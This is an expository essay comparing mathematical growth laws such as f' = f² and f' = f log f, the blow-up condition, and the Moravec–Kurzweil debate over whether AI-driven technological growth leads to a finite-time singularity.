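# Growth laws for technology: f' = f², f' = f log f, and whether intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources

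## Two growth laws and the assumption that separates them

A growth law is an equation that gives the speed at which a quantity grows as a function of its current size. Economists write such equations for population, output and knowledge, and since the 1980s a few computer scientists and philosophers have written them for artificial intelligence. Under some growth laws, including f' = f², the quantity passes every finite level before a definite date, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up, or a singularity. Under others, including f' = f log f, it stays finite at every date. If technology improves at a rate proportional to the intelligence working on it, which of these two laws it follows depends on whether we assume that intelligence grows in proportion to resources or only in proportion to their logarithm.

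### Speeds, growth rates and logarithms

Let f be the level of some technology, such as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 of computer hardware can do. The derivative of f, written f' and read "f prime", is the rate at which f is changing at a given moment. For example, a car's speed is the derivative of the distance it has covered.

The growth rate is f'/f, the speed divided by the level, or the proportional increase per unit of time. If a bank adds 1% of the balance to an account every year, the growth rate is 1% a year whether the account holds $100 or $1 million, although f' is $1 a year in the first case and $10,000 a year in the second. The balance doubles about every 70 years.

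A logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1,000,000 is 6. Multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to its logarithm, and doubling it adds about 0.3, whether from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million. In the formulas below, "log" means the logarithm to base e (about 2.718), which mathematicians mostly prefer because it makes formulas shorter. Switching from base ten to base e multiplies every logarithm by about 2.3.

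An input has logarithmic returns when the output rises with the logarithm of the input, so every tenfold increase in the input adds the same amount to the output. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites an example from the study of science called Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of total investment. Exponentially growing budgets therefore produce important discoveries at only a steady rate.

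The baseline for everything else is the law f' = f, under which the growth rate is constant and equal to one. Its solution is

f = f0 e^t

where f0 is the level at the start and t is the time since then. Each unit of time multiplies f by e, and each doubling takes the same 0.69 units of time as the one before. This is exponential growth. It outruns any straight line, and there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

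### Good's feedback argument

Under exponential growth, the level rises but the growth rate stays constant. The reason to expect something else from AI goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He had described the idea as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

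Good makes his argument in words and doesn't specify whether the improvements from one machine to the next get smaller or larger. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capability results from using existing capability to make improvements. A growth law is a guess about those returns, written as an equation.

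The guess matters only if reinvestment is continual. In an earlier essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared two savers. One buys a single bond and spends the interest every year, so his income rises once by a fixed amount and his total earnings still grow linearly. The other keeps reinvesting the interest in more bonds, so her wealth grows exponentially. Engineers who use somewhat better computers than their predecessors may be more like the first saver, if computers never limited their work.

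### From one premise to two laws

Suppose that technology's growth rate is proportional to the intelligence at work on it. Writing I for that intelligence, and choosing units so that the constant of proportionality is one,

f'/f = I

Doubling intelligence then doubles the percentage improvement per year. This premise suits technologies in which an advance multiplies existing performance. For example, a design trick that makes chips 10% faster adds more calculations per second to a fast chip than to a slow one. Both laws derived below depend on this premise, and they would give slower growth if a unit of intelligence added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage.

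When I is constant, as with a fixed group of human researchers of fixed ability, the premise gives exponential growth. Feedback arises when I depends on f, which here represents both the level of technology and the resources (chiefly computing) that intelligence runs on.

Take first the case where intelligence is proportional to resources. With I = f, the premise becomes f'/f = f, and multiplying both sides by f gives

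f' = f²

In an example from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, human chip designers double the speed of computers every eighteen months. If the designers are instead software running on the chips they produce, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes nine months and the third takes four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would take only thirty-six months in total. Yudkowsky wrote his equation for the designers' accumulated thinking time, but the equivalent equation for chip speed is f' = f², apart from a constant. He did not think the scenario realistic, and he pointed out that the minds in it get faster but not smarter. That limits the example, because proportionality is easiest to believe when "intelligence" means the amount of thinking done.

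Now let intelligence be proportional to the logarithm of resources. With I = log f, the same premise gives f'/f = log f, and so

f' = f log f

The feedback remains but is much weaker. If resources grow from ten units to a thousand, intelligence grows a hundredfold in the proportional case but only triples in the logarithmic case, since the base-ten logarithm goes from 1 to 3.

Both equations have short solutions. For f' = f², it helps to follow 1/f instead of f. As f rises, 1/f falls, and under this law it falls at a constant speed of one per unit of time. It starts at 1/f0, so after a time t it stands at 1/f0 − t, and turning the fraction over again gives

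f = f0/(1 − f0 t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/f0, which we call t*. f passes every finite level before t*. This is called hyperbolic growth because the curve is a hyperbola.

For f' = f log f, the quantity to follow is log f. By a standard rule of calculus the derivative of log f is the growth rate f'/f, which under this law is log f itself. So log f obeys the baseline law and grows exponentially, from log f0 to (log f0) e^t, and f is

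f = f0^(e^t)

that is, f0 raised to the power e^t. This is double exponential growth. The exponent e^t is enormous before long but finite at every date, and f is therefore finite too.

The second solution describes growth only if f0 is above 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so technology that starts at 1 stays there. Below 1 the logarithm is negative, so technology decays. In effect, intelligence is zero at f = 1, and anyone using the law has to decide what quantity of resources that represents. The law f' = f² doesn't require this choice, because changing the units changes only the constant in front.

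To compare the shapes fairly, one can choose the constants so that all three laws start at a level of 10 and a growth rate of 10% a year.

| Years from start | Constant growth rate | Growth rate proportional to log f | Growth rate proportional to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 30.1 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 35.0 | no finite value |
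| 50 | 1,484 | about 590 million | – |
| 100 | about 220,000 | a number of 77 digits | – |

For the first five years the columns differ by little more than the error in many historical estimates. After that the hyperbola grows much faster. Its first doubling takes five years, its second two and a half, and its third one and a quarter, so nearly all of the climb falls in the last months before year ten. The double exponential never becomes infinite at a finite date. Its level squares about every sixteen years, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

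In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that models of AI improving AI usually take the form f' = k f^p, where k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Within that family, p = 1 gives exponential growth, and every p above 1, even 1.001, gives a blow-up, meaning that f reaches infinity in finite time. This family excludes laws such as f' = f log f, which grow faster than exponentially without blowing up. The growth rate of f' = f log f rises without limit, but the total time needed to climb through all the levels is infinite, whereas for f' = f² it is finite.

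### What a mathematical singularity claims

Outside mathematics, the word "singularity" has many meanings. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* made it a name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, Good's intelligence explosion and a horizon past which nobody can predict events. Another is infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible.

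A mathematical singularity is a property of an equation's solution, and researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before t*. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a real infinity. Yudkowsky derived a blow-up from his chip designers, but added that infinite computation in finite time would require physical laws different in character from any now known. Exponential models have the same weakness in a milder form. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply exponentially until the food runs short, but biologists still use the exponential model for the early hours.

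Sandberg describes growth theorists who accept a law for knowledge only if knowledge neither becomes infinite nor starts from zero at a finite date. Of the laws f' = k f^p, only exponential growth (p = 1) meets both conditions. He objects that such an abstract model doesn't need to hold for all time, and points out that physicists have not abandoned the equations of gravity, which also have singularities. His objection seems right. A law that gives an impossible value at t* must fail somewhere, but it remains open how much of the growth before t* it describes correctly.

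In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the second point in a comment below the post. He noted that the growth rate of the human population had once been about 0.001% a year, and later 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but asked whether they might still reach 10% or 100% a year before some limit stops them, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

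The choice between the two laws matters even if every curve eventually flattens. Suppose the technology in the table has a ceiling of 1,000, a hundred times its starting level. It reaches the ceiling after 9.9 years under the hyperbolic law, about 25 under the double exponential, and about 46 under the plain exponential. If the ceiling is 1,000,000 instead, the hyperbolic law still takes just under ten years, while the other two take about 41 and 115. Raising the ceiling adds almost no time under the hyperbolic law, and this is the part of the claim that can be true in a finite world.

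This leaves three questions. The first is which growth laws blow up, given that f' = f² does and f' = f log f does not. The second is whether intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources behind it. The third is what the records of population, economic output, research and computing show about the law that technology has followed so far.

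## When a growth law reaches infinity in finite time

Any growth law for a single quantity f has the form f' = F(f), where F gives the speed of growth at each level. The laws f' = f² and f' = f log f have short solutions that show whether f becomes infinite in finite time. Most growth laws have no such solution, but a simpler test needs only F.

### The time needed to climb

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes one-fiftieth of an hour to cover a kilometre. In the same way, technology at level f rises at speed F(f), so it takes a time df/F(f) to climb a small step df. Adding up these times for every step from today's level f0 to infinity gives

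t* = ∫ df/F(f), from f0 to infinity

If the total is finite, f passes every level before t*; otherwise f keeps growing but stays finite at every date. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the blow-up condition, and mathematicians call it the Osgood condition. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states that it is necessary and sufficient for blow-up, as long as F varies smoothly enough and is positive at every level from f0 upwards. F must be positive because f cannot climb past a level where F is zero.

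For f' = f, the integral of 1/f is log f, so the time to grow from f0 to A is log(A/f0). This time increases without limit as A increases, so f never reaches infinity in finite time.

For f' = f², the time to reach A is 1/f0 − 1/A. As A goes to infinity, this time approaches t* = 1/f0, which is also when the solution of the equation becomes infinite.

For f' = f^1.1, the time to reach A is 10/f0^0.1 − 10/A^0.1. The second term again vanishes as A grows, though much more slowly, so t* = 10 when f0 = 1.

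For f' = f log f, the substitution u = log f gives du = df/f, so df/(f log f) becomes du/u, whose integral is log u. The time to reach A is therefore log log A − log log f0. The double logarithm rises very slowly, from 2.6 when A is a million to 5.4 when A is 10¹⁰⁰, but it has no upper limit, so f does not reach infinity in finite time.

Doubling times show the same thing without calculus. In the table, every law starts at f = 1 except f' = f log f, which starts at f = 2 because it produces no growth at 1.

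| Growth law | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f' = f | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| f' = f log f | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | infinite |
| f' = f^1.1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 10 |
| f' = f² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1 |

Under f' = f^1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so the doubling times have a finite sum. Under f' = f log f, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number. Yet f' = f log f is well ahead from the second doubling on, and doublings under f' = f^1.1 don't become shorter than its doublings until the 53rd, after f has grown by a factor of more than four quadrillion. A law that reaches infinity in finite time can therefore be much slower than one that doesn't, over any range people are likely to observe.

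### How far away the blow-up lies

For the general power law f' = k f^p, with p above 1, the integral comes to

t* = 1/((p − 1) k f0^(p−1))

The product k f0^(p−1) is f'/f at the start, which is today's growth rate. So the formula simplifies to

t* = 1/((p − 1) × today's growth rate)

At an initial growth rate of 2% a year, the blow-up is 50 years away for p = 2, 500 years away for p = 1.1, and 50,000 years away for p = 1.001. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same pattern by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which gives a blow-up at time n when the initial growth rate is 1. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity "recedes farther and farther into the future, but never actually goes away".

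When the blow-up is further away, growth also accelerates more gradually. Under a power law the growth rate is proportional to f^(p−1), so with p = 2 it doubles whenever f doubles. With p = 1.1, a millionfold rise in f raises the growth rate only from 2% a year to about 8%. If technology could improve only a millionfold, it would reach that limit after about 370 years with p = 1.1, compared with about 690 under plain exponential growth. Most people would not call that difference an explosion. Knowing that p exceeds 1 therefore does little to help us predict the coming decades unless we also know by how much.

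### Three curves with the same start

The earlier comparison of the two laws gave them the same starting level and the same starting growth rate. A closer match also makes the growth rate rise equally fast at the beginning. Take f = 1 as the starting level and 2% a year as the growth rate, and let the three laws be

- f' = 0.02 f, an exponential
- f' = 0.02 f (1 + log f), a double exponential
- f' = 0.02 f², a hyperbola

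Adding 1 to the logarithm gives the double exponential a positive growth rate at f = 1. Its solution is e^(e^(0.02t) − 1).

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.0 |
| 49.5 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no finite value |

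The last two columns stay close for so long because the double exponential and the hyperbola have the same power series up to the x² term, where x = 0.02t. The double exponential is 1 + x + x² + (5/6)x³ + … and the hyperbola is 1 + x + x² + x³ + …, so they first differ by x³/6, which is tiny while x is small. The exponential is 1 + x + x²/2 + …, which differs from both at the x² term.

After ten years the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by less than 0.2%, while the exponential is 2.3% below the hyperbola. Data with errors of 1% could therefore rule out a constant growth rate within a decade, but could not show whether a blow-up was coming. Even at year 25, halfway to the blow-up, the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by only about 4%.

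### Laws on the borderline

Since f' = f log f never blows up and f' = f^1.1 does, there must be a border somewhere between them. The substitution u = log f is a convenient way to find it, because f becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does. Dividing a growth law by f gives the law for u:

- f' = f log f becomes u' = u, so the logarithm grows exponentially
- f' = f log f log log f becomes u' = u log u, so the logarithm grows double exponentially and f itself grows as a triple exponential
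- f' = f (log f)² becomes u' = u², so the logarithm follows a hyperbola and blows up

We can repeat the step as often as we like. Multiplying by a further log log log f gives a quadruple exponential, which is still finite at every date. But raising the last factor in any of these products to a power above 1 produces a blow-up. For example, f' = f (log f)^1.001 becomes u' = u^1.001, a power law with p above 1. (The factors must also be positive, so a law containing log log f needs a starting level above e.)

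Moravec built the same sequence of laws using 1 + log x in place of log x, which avoids the trouble with negative logarithms. He wondered what would happen if one kept adding factors forever. The product of all of them is infinite for every x above 1, because the successive factors approach 1 too slowly, so the sequence has no final law. More generally, there is no slowest law that reaches infinity in finite time, since for each one there is another that grows more slowly and still reaches infinity in finite time.

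Ord lists many growth laws, some of which reach infinity in finite time and some of which don't. The selection below omits constants and shows how f behaves at high levels.

| F(f) | Growth of f over time | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/f | √t | No |
| constant | t | No |
| √f | t² | No |
| f | e^t | No |
| f log f | e^(e^t) | No |
| f log f log log f | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| f log f (log log f)² | e^(e^(1/(t* − t))) | Yes |
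| f (log f)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| f^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| f² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| f³ | 1/√(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^f | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

The table also shows that a growth law can reach infinity in finite time without being hyperbolic. Ord points out that f' = f (log f)² eventually produces faster growth than any hyperbola, but spreads that growth more evenly over the time before t*. Under f' = e^f, growth lags behind any hyperbola until the last moment.

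For example, we can choose constants so that each law starts at 1, initially grows at 2% a year and blows up in year 50. In year 45, f' = 0.02 f (1 + log f)² is at about 8,100, the hyperbola is at 10, and f' = 0.02 e^(f−1) is at only 3.3. The third law is still at about 14 one hour before t*, and for more than 49 years it stays below the double exponential, which never blows up.

Economists describe exponential growth as a "knife-edge" case of f' = k f^p, since p must be exactly 1. Ord acknowledges that a real process might then seem even less likely to follow f' = f log f, which falls between exponential growth and the laws that blow up. He replies that this judgement assumes a power law with a random exponent. If one mechanism supplies a factor of f and another supplies a factor of log f, no exponent needs to be fine-tuned. I find this argument convincing, but it depends on such mechanisms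 existing, and Ord himself thinks that small additional effects could easily push a process out of this intermediate range.

### Units and the Gompertz curve

The forecasts of f' = f log f depend on the choice of units, because the law produces no growth at f = 1. For a data centre that performs 10^15 operations a second, log f is 34.5 if we count single operations and zero if we count quadrillions of them.

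The complete form of the law is f' = k f log(f/c), where c is a fixed level of technology in the same units as f. Technology grows when f is above c, stays constant when f equals c, and shrinks when f is below c. Changing the units multiplies f and c by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the matched comparison, c was 1/e, or about 37% of the starting level, because 1 + log f = log(f/c) when c = 1/e.

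The choice of c strongly affects how fast growth accelerates. Under this law the growth rate itself grows exponentially at rate k, and today's growth rate is k log(f0/c). Suppose today's growth rate is 2% a year. If c is 37% of today's level of f, k is also 2%, and the growth rate doubles every 35 years. If c is a quadrillionth of today's level, k is only 0.06%, and the growth rate takes about 1,200 years to double, so for practical purposes f would grow as an ordinary exponential.

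Reversing the sign gives f' = k f log(c/f), the Gompertz curve. Growth slows as f approaches c from below, so c is a ceiling. Biologists use this curve to model tumours. *Analysing the Structural Identifiability and Observability of Mechanistic Models of Tumour Growth* gives the law as an exponential term minus a term proportional to N log N, where N is the number of cells. The N log N term slows tumour growth because it is subtracted, whereas the f log f term in f' = f log f accelerates technology.

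Martinez, González and Terçariol (2008), in *Continuous growth models in terms of generalized logarithm and exponential functions*, compare the Gompertz curve with the logistic curve, another standard model of growth towards a ceiling. The growth rate falls in proportion to f in the logistic model, but in proportion to log f in the Gompertz model. They show that when the sign of the logistic law is reversed, the ceiling becomes a threshold. A population that starts below it dies out, and one that starts above it becomes infinite in finite time. Reversing the sign of the Gompertz law gives a double exponential, which stays finite at all finite times. The two reversed laws therefore differ in the same way as f' = f² and f' = f log f, and biologists routinely fit the original two curves to the same kind of data.

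### A small power that imitates a logarithm

Martinez and colleagues join the logistic and Gompertz models into one family by means of the function

(f^q − 1)/q

At q = 1 this is f − 1, which belongs to the logistic model. As q shrinks towards zero, the function approaches log f and the family approaches the Gompertz model. A sufficiently small power can therefore approximate a logarithm as closely as we like over a finite range.

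With q = 0.01, the function equals 2.33 at f = 10, where the logarithm is 2.30. At f = 1,000 the values are 7.15 and 6.91, and at a million they are 14.8 and 13.8. The gap never exceeds about 7% over this millionfold range. It grows to about 19% after a quadrillionfold rise, but a researcher fitting both functions to data could shrink it by adjusting the constants.

Suppose that this function, rather than log f, describes how intelligence depends on resources. The growth law becomes f' = k f (f^0.01 − 1)/0.01. When f is large, this behaves like a power law with p = 1.01, so f reaches infinity in finite time. If k is 2% a year and f starts at e (about 2.7), technology reaches a million after 131 years under the logarithmic law and after 128 years with the small power. With the small power, it reaches infinity after about 230 years, when the logarithmic law gives a number with 44 digits.

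Finding that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources over six orders of magnitude would not rule out a blow-up, because a small power of resources would fit almost as well. But if physical limits stop growth below the enormous levels at which the two laws diverge, both laws give nearly the same history, and it hardly matters which is right.

### Plotting the growth rate against log f

Growth laws are easier to compare on a plot of the growth rate f'/f against log f than on a plot of f against time, where they all produce a rising curve. An exponential appears as a flat line. The law f' = k f log(f/c) appears as a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at log c, so the plot also gives an estimate of c. A power law appears as an exponential curve, bending upwards, and the Gompertz model appears as a straight line sloping down.

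The next table gives growth rates in per cent a year for four laws that start together. Since f doubles from one row to the next, the rows are equally spaced in log f.

| Level f | F = 0.02 f | F = 0.02 f (1 + log f) | F = 0.02 f^1.1 | F = 0.02 f² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.39 | 2.14 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.77 | 2.30 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 6.16 | 2.46 | 16.00 |

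With p = 2, three doublings are enough to distinguish the power law from the double exponential if we can measure growth rates to within about a percentage point. The diagnostic fails with p = 1.1 because the growth rate departs from a straight line by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in a real series. A researcher would probably report a straight line, infer a law of the form f log(f/c) with a very small c, and wrongly conclude that no blow-up was possible.

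Estimating p directly does not solve the problem. Over a short stretch, p is roughly the percentage rise in the speed F when f rises by 1%, which economists call an elasticity. For F = f (1 + log f), this local exponent is 1 + 1/(1 + log f). It equals 2 at f = 1, 1.42 at f = 4 and 1.07 at f = 1,000,000. A researcher who measured it at any of these levels and assumed it stayed constant would forecast a blow-up. Knowing that the exponent drifts towards 1 is not enough either, because it also does so under f' = f (1 + log f)², which does blow up.

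### Why a finite record cannot settle it

Ord gives the example of an AI capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year, but it is finite at every date. The growth is therefore not hyperbolic, though a reader of the economics-inspired models might think it is because the growth rate is rising.

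Ord's example is even milder than f' = f log f. If we treat the figures as growth rates at successive moments, a double exponential that passed through 10% and 20% would reach 40% next. A hyperbola through the same two points would reach infinity at the third, because under hyperbolic growth the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line, here from 10 to 5 to 0. On the plot against log f, Ord's sequence follows a square-root curve, which bends downwards. Rising growth rates are thus compatible with all three kinds of growth, but the third figure already counts against the double exponential and the hyperbola.

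A steady growth rate doesn't rule out a blow-up either. Suppose technology follows the hyperbolic law f' = 0.02 f² until it reaches a level of 10 in year 45. A bottleneck then holds growth to 2% a year until the level reaches 100, after which the hyperbolic law resumes. The bottleneck lasts 115 years, during which growth is exponential. When it ends, the growth rate jumps to 200% a year and the blow-up is six months away. If the bottleneck were permanent, there would be no blow-up, but the growth record until the level reached 100 would be the same.

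Blow-up depends on the total of 1/F over all levels, so slow growth in one range can't prevent it if growth is fast enough at higher levels. F doesn't have to curve upwards everywhere. For example, f² (2 + sin f) repeatedly switches between curving upwards and downwards, but it never drops below f², so f' = f² (2 + sin f) blows up at least as soon as f' = f² from the same starting level. Random disturbances need not change whether blow-up happens. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) extends similar conditions to a large class of random processes.

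Researchers sometimes infer more from a finite record than it can support. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) compares an exponential with a power law that has a finite-time singularity. It finds that the growth rate of atmospheric carbon dioxide was most likely accelerating, and describes this as consistent with the power law. An accelerating growth rate is good evidence against the exponential but much weaker evidence for a singularity, because the comparison leaves out laws such as f' = f log f, whose growth rates also accelerate.

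*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), by contrast, proposes a model that reaches infinity in finite time and states that current exponential trends are fully consistent with it. That may well be true, but the trends are equally consistent with continued exponential growth, so they don't particularly support the model.

Ichida studies equations in which the speed of growth can depend on an accumulated memory of past levels, which fades over time, as well as the current level. In one example, the speed is that memory raised to a power p above 1. The quantity blows up, but it wouldn't grow at all without the memory term, so applying the blow-up condition to the equation without that term would give the wrong answer. Technology plausibly has such a term, since researchers build on earlier results as well as current equipment. Delays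 in the feedback loop can have the opposite effect.

Ord accepts that a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for a blow-up and one below 1 is some evidence against. This seems reasonable when the exponent is well away from 1, but near 1, small measurement errors can reverse the forecast. Even a good fit to past data can give a false forecast, as it did for human population. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms a historical hyperbolic pattern that an earlier fit had extrapolated to infinity in 2026, and reports that this growth has ended. The extrapolation depended on assuming that growth would keep the same form. Any forecast of a blow-up, or of its absence, needs a reason to expect a particular F at levels that nobody has yet observed.

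## The Moravec and Kurzweil exchange over the right equation

Between 1999 and 2003, Hans Moravec and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil looked for such a reason in the case of computing. Vernor Vinge joined their discussion, which is known as the Singularity Math Trialogue. The main dispute was over how much faster computers become as people learn more about building them. Depending on the answer, the same feedback loop gives an exponential, a double exponential or a blow-up.

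### Innovations that multiply one another

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works with two quantities. W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers. He assumed that each addition to W multiplies V, and chose units so that

V = e^W

He was thinking of independent innovations. A better algorithm might give the same result with half the computation, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make computers eight times as effective.

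The outcome then depends on who produces the knowledge. A constant number of humans working without help add to W at a steady rate, so W = t and V = e^t, which is the familiar exponential growth of computing power. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then W' = V. The chain rule gives

V' = e^W × W' = V × V = V²

This is the law f' = f², and speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

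Moravec thought it most realistic that humans keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. In that case W' = 1 + V, where the 1 is the human contribution, and the growth law for speed is V' = V + V². Its solution is

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

with the blow-up at t = 0. Computers contribute as much as humans when V = 1, and from that moment the blow-up is 0.69 units of time away, exactly one doubling time of the old human-driven exponential. If humans alone would double computer speed every eighteen months, the singularity comes eighteen months after computers draw level. Ten years before the singularity, computers contribute only 1% as much as humans, and their help raises the growth rate from about 46.2% a year to 46.7%. Nobody looking at the record at that point would notice.

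### How far the premise can be weakened

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil instead made speed V proportional to knowledge W. With V = c1 W and W' = c2 V, we get W' = c1 c2 W, so knowledge grows as an ordinary exponential.

Kurzweil's defence of the proportional premise is weak. He notes that useful algorithms accumulate incrementally, and compares them with the modules that some evolutionary psychologists think evolution added to the brain. But this describes how knowledge builds up over time, not how speed depends on knowledge. He also calls the premise conservative, because innovations generally multiply speed, and Moravec uses one of the same examples, a type of circuit called CMOS. Kurzweil's appendix therefore largely supports Moravec on the point in dispute.

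Moravec conceded that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* mentions this concession. Moravec also tried several weaker premises, and most of them still led to a singularity, so he was not giving up the idea.

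The table shows what happens when computers produce all the knowledge (W' = V). It adds the case V = W^1.1 to Moravec's own cases.

| Speed as a function of knowledge | Growth law for speed | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | V' = V² | Yes |
| V = e^√W | V' = V²/(2 log V) | Yes |
| V = W² | V' = 2 V^1.5 | Yes |
| V = W^1.1 | V' = 1.1 V^1.09 | Yes |
| V = W | V' = V | No |

In general, V = W^a gives a growth exponent p = 2 − 1/a, which is above 1 whenever a is above 1. Kurzweil's premise that V is proportional to W is the boundary case, where a = 1 and p = 1.

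The case V = W² surprised Moravec, who had expected it to be tame. It can be read as saying that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. Even these modest effects together make total computing power reach infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil's exponential therefore requires knowledge to improve computers without also increasing how many the world builds.

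### Resources that grow for outside reasons

A plain exponential did not satisfy Kurzweil either, since he read the historical computing data as showing a growth rate that was itself rising. His appendix gets this acceleration by adding the resources deployed for computation, N, and assuming that they grow exponentially:

N = c3 e^(c4 t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to both computer speed and resources, so W' = c2 N V. Substituting V = c1 W gives a growth rate of

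W'/W = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t)

The growth rate rises exponentially, and W follows a double exponential.

This is the same kind of curve as f' = f log f produces, but here the growth rate depends on the date. If the world's knowledge doubled overnight, its growth rate would stay the same, whereas under f' = f log f it would rise. If the economy stopped supplying more resources, acceleration would stop.

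Sandberg asks why resources should grow at a steady exponential rate regardless of knowledge, when knowledge presumably helps the economy that pays for them. He argues that any positive feedback from W to N would give the model a finite-time singularity. The question is fair, particularly since Kurzweil himself says that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. But not every positive feedback produces a singularity. If N rises with a power of W, even W^0.1, then W' is proportional to W^1.1 and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. If N rises only with log W, then W' = W log W and knowledge stays finite at every date.

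### The equation of October 2003

In 1999 Moravec had found the territory between V = W and V = W² hard to analyse, and supposed that growth just short of a singularity would be "non-computably rapid". When he returned to the problem in October 2003, he found something much more ordinary there. Moravec tried

x' = x(1 + log x), starting from x = 1

and obtained x = exp(e^t − 1), the same double exponential as in the matched comparison, with no blow-up.

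Kurzweil adopted the logarithmic form. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he says he finds it hard to justify theoretically that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to a power above 1. He thought he could justify a rate proportional to its size times the logarithm of its size. Ord arrived at the same form independently and later discovered that Kurzweil had proposed it.

The appendix gives W = exp(e^t) as the solution of W' = W + W log W, but that function solves W' = W log W. The solution of the printed equation that starts at W = 1 is Moravec's exp(e^t − 1). The two functions differ by a constant factor of e, so the slip doesn't affect the conclusion that W remains finite.

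### Is a network worth n log n?

Kurzweil took the logarithm from the economics of networks. If the internet doubles in size, he argued, its value to him increases but does not double. He put the value to each user at log n, where n is the number of users, so the whole network is worth n log n. The better-known Metcalfe's law puts the network's value at n², because each of n users can connect with n − 1 others.

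Whether a singularity occurs depends on which of these rules holds. If knowledge W grows at a rate equal to the value of a network of size W, Metcalfe's law gives W' = W², which becomes infinite in finite time, while the n log n rule gives W' = W log W, which does not.

Others later made a fuller case for n log n. In a preliminary paper, Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) argued that Metcalfe's law wrongly treats all connections as equally valuable. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006) brought the argument to a wide audience of engineers in *Metcalfe's law is wrong*. They used Zipf's law, under which the second most valuable item is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. If a member's n contacts follow this pattern, their combined value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times that of the most valuable contact, or about log n times. Summing over all n members gives a total value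 that grows roughly as n log n.

Merging two separate networks of 1,048,576 members each would add 5% to their combined value under n log n and 100% under Metcalfe's law, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), a news item about the preliminary paper.

Briscoe and his co-authors also argued that, if Metcalfe's law were true, any two networks ought to interconnect, whatever their sizes. Under the n² rule, linking networks of m and n members adds mn to the value on each side, so both gain equally. Van Hove (2014) shows that this argument is flawed, but he considers the choice between the two rules an empirical matter and takes no side.

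Chalasani (2008), in *On the Value of a Social Network*, computed values for simulated networks. The results supported n log n for networks with the small-world and scale-free structures common in social networks, while random networks had values between n log n and n².

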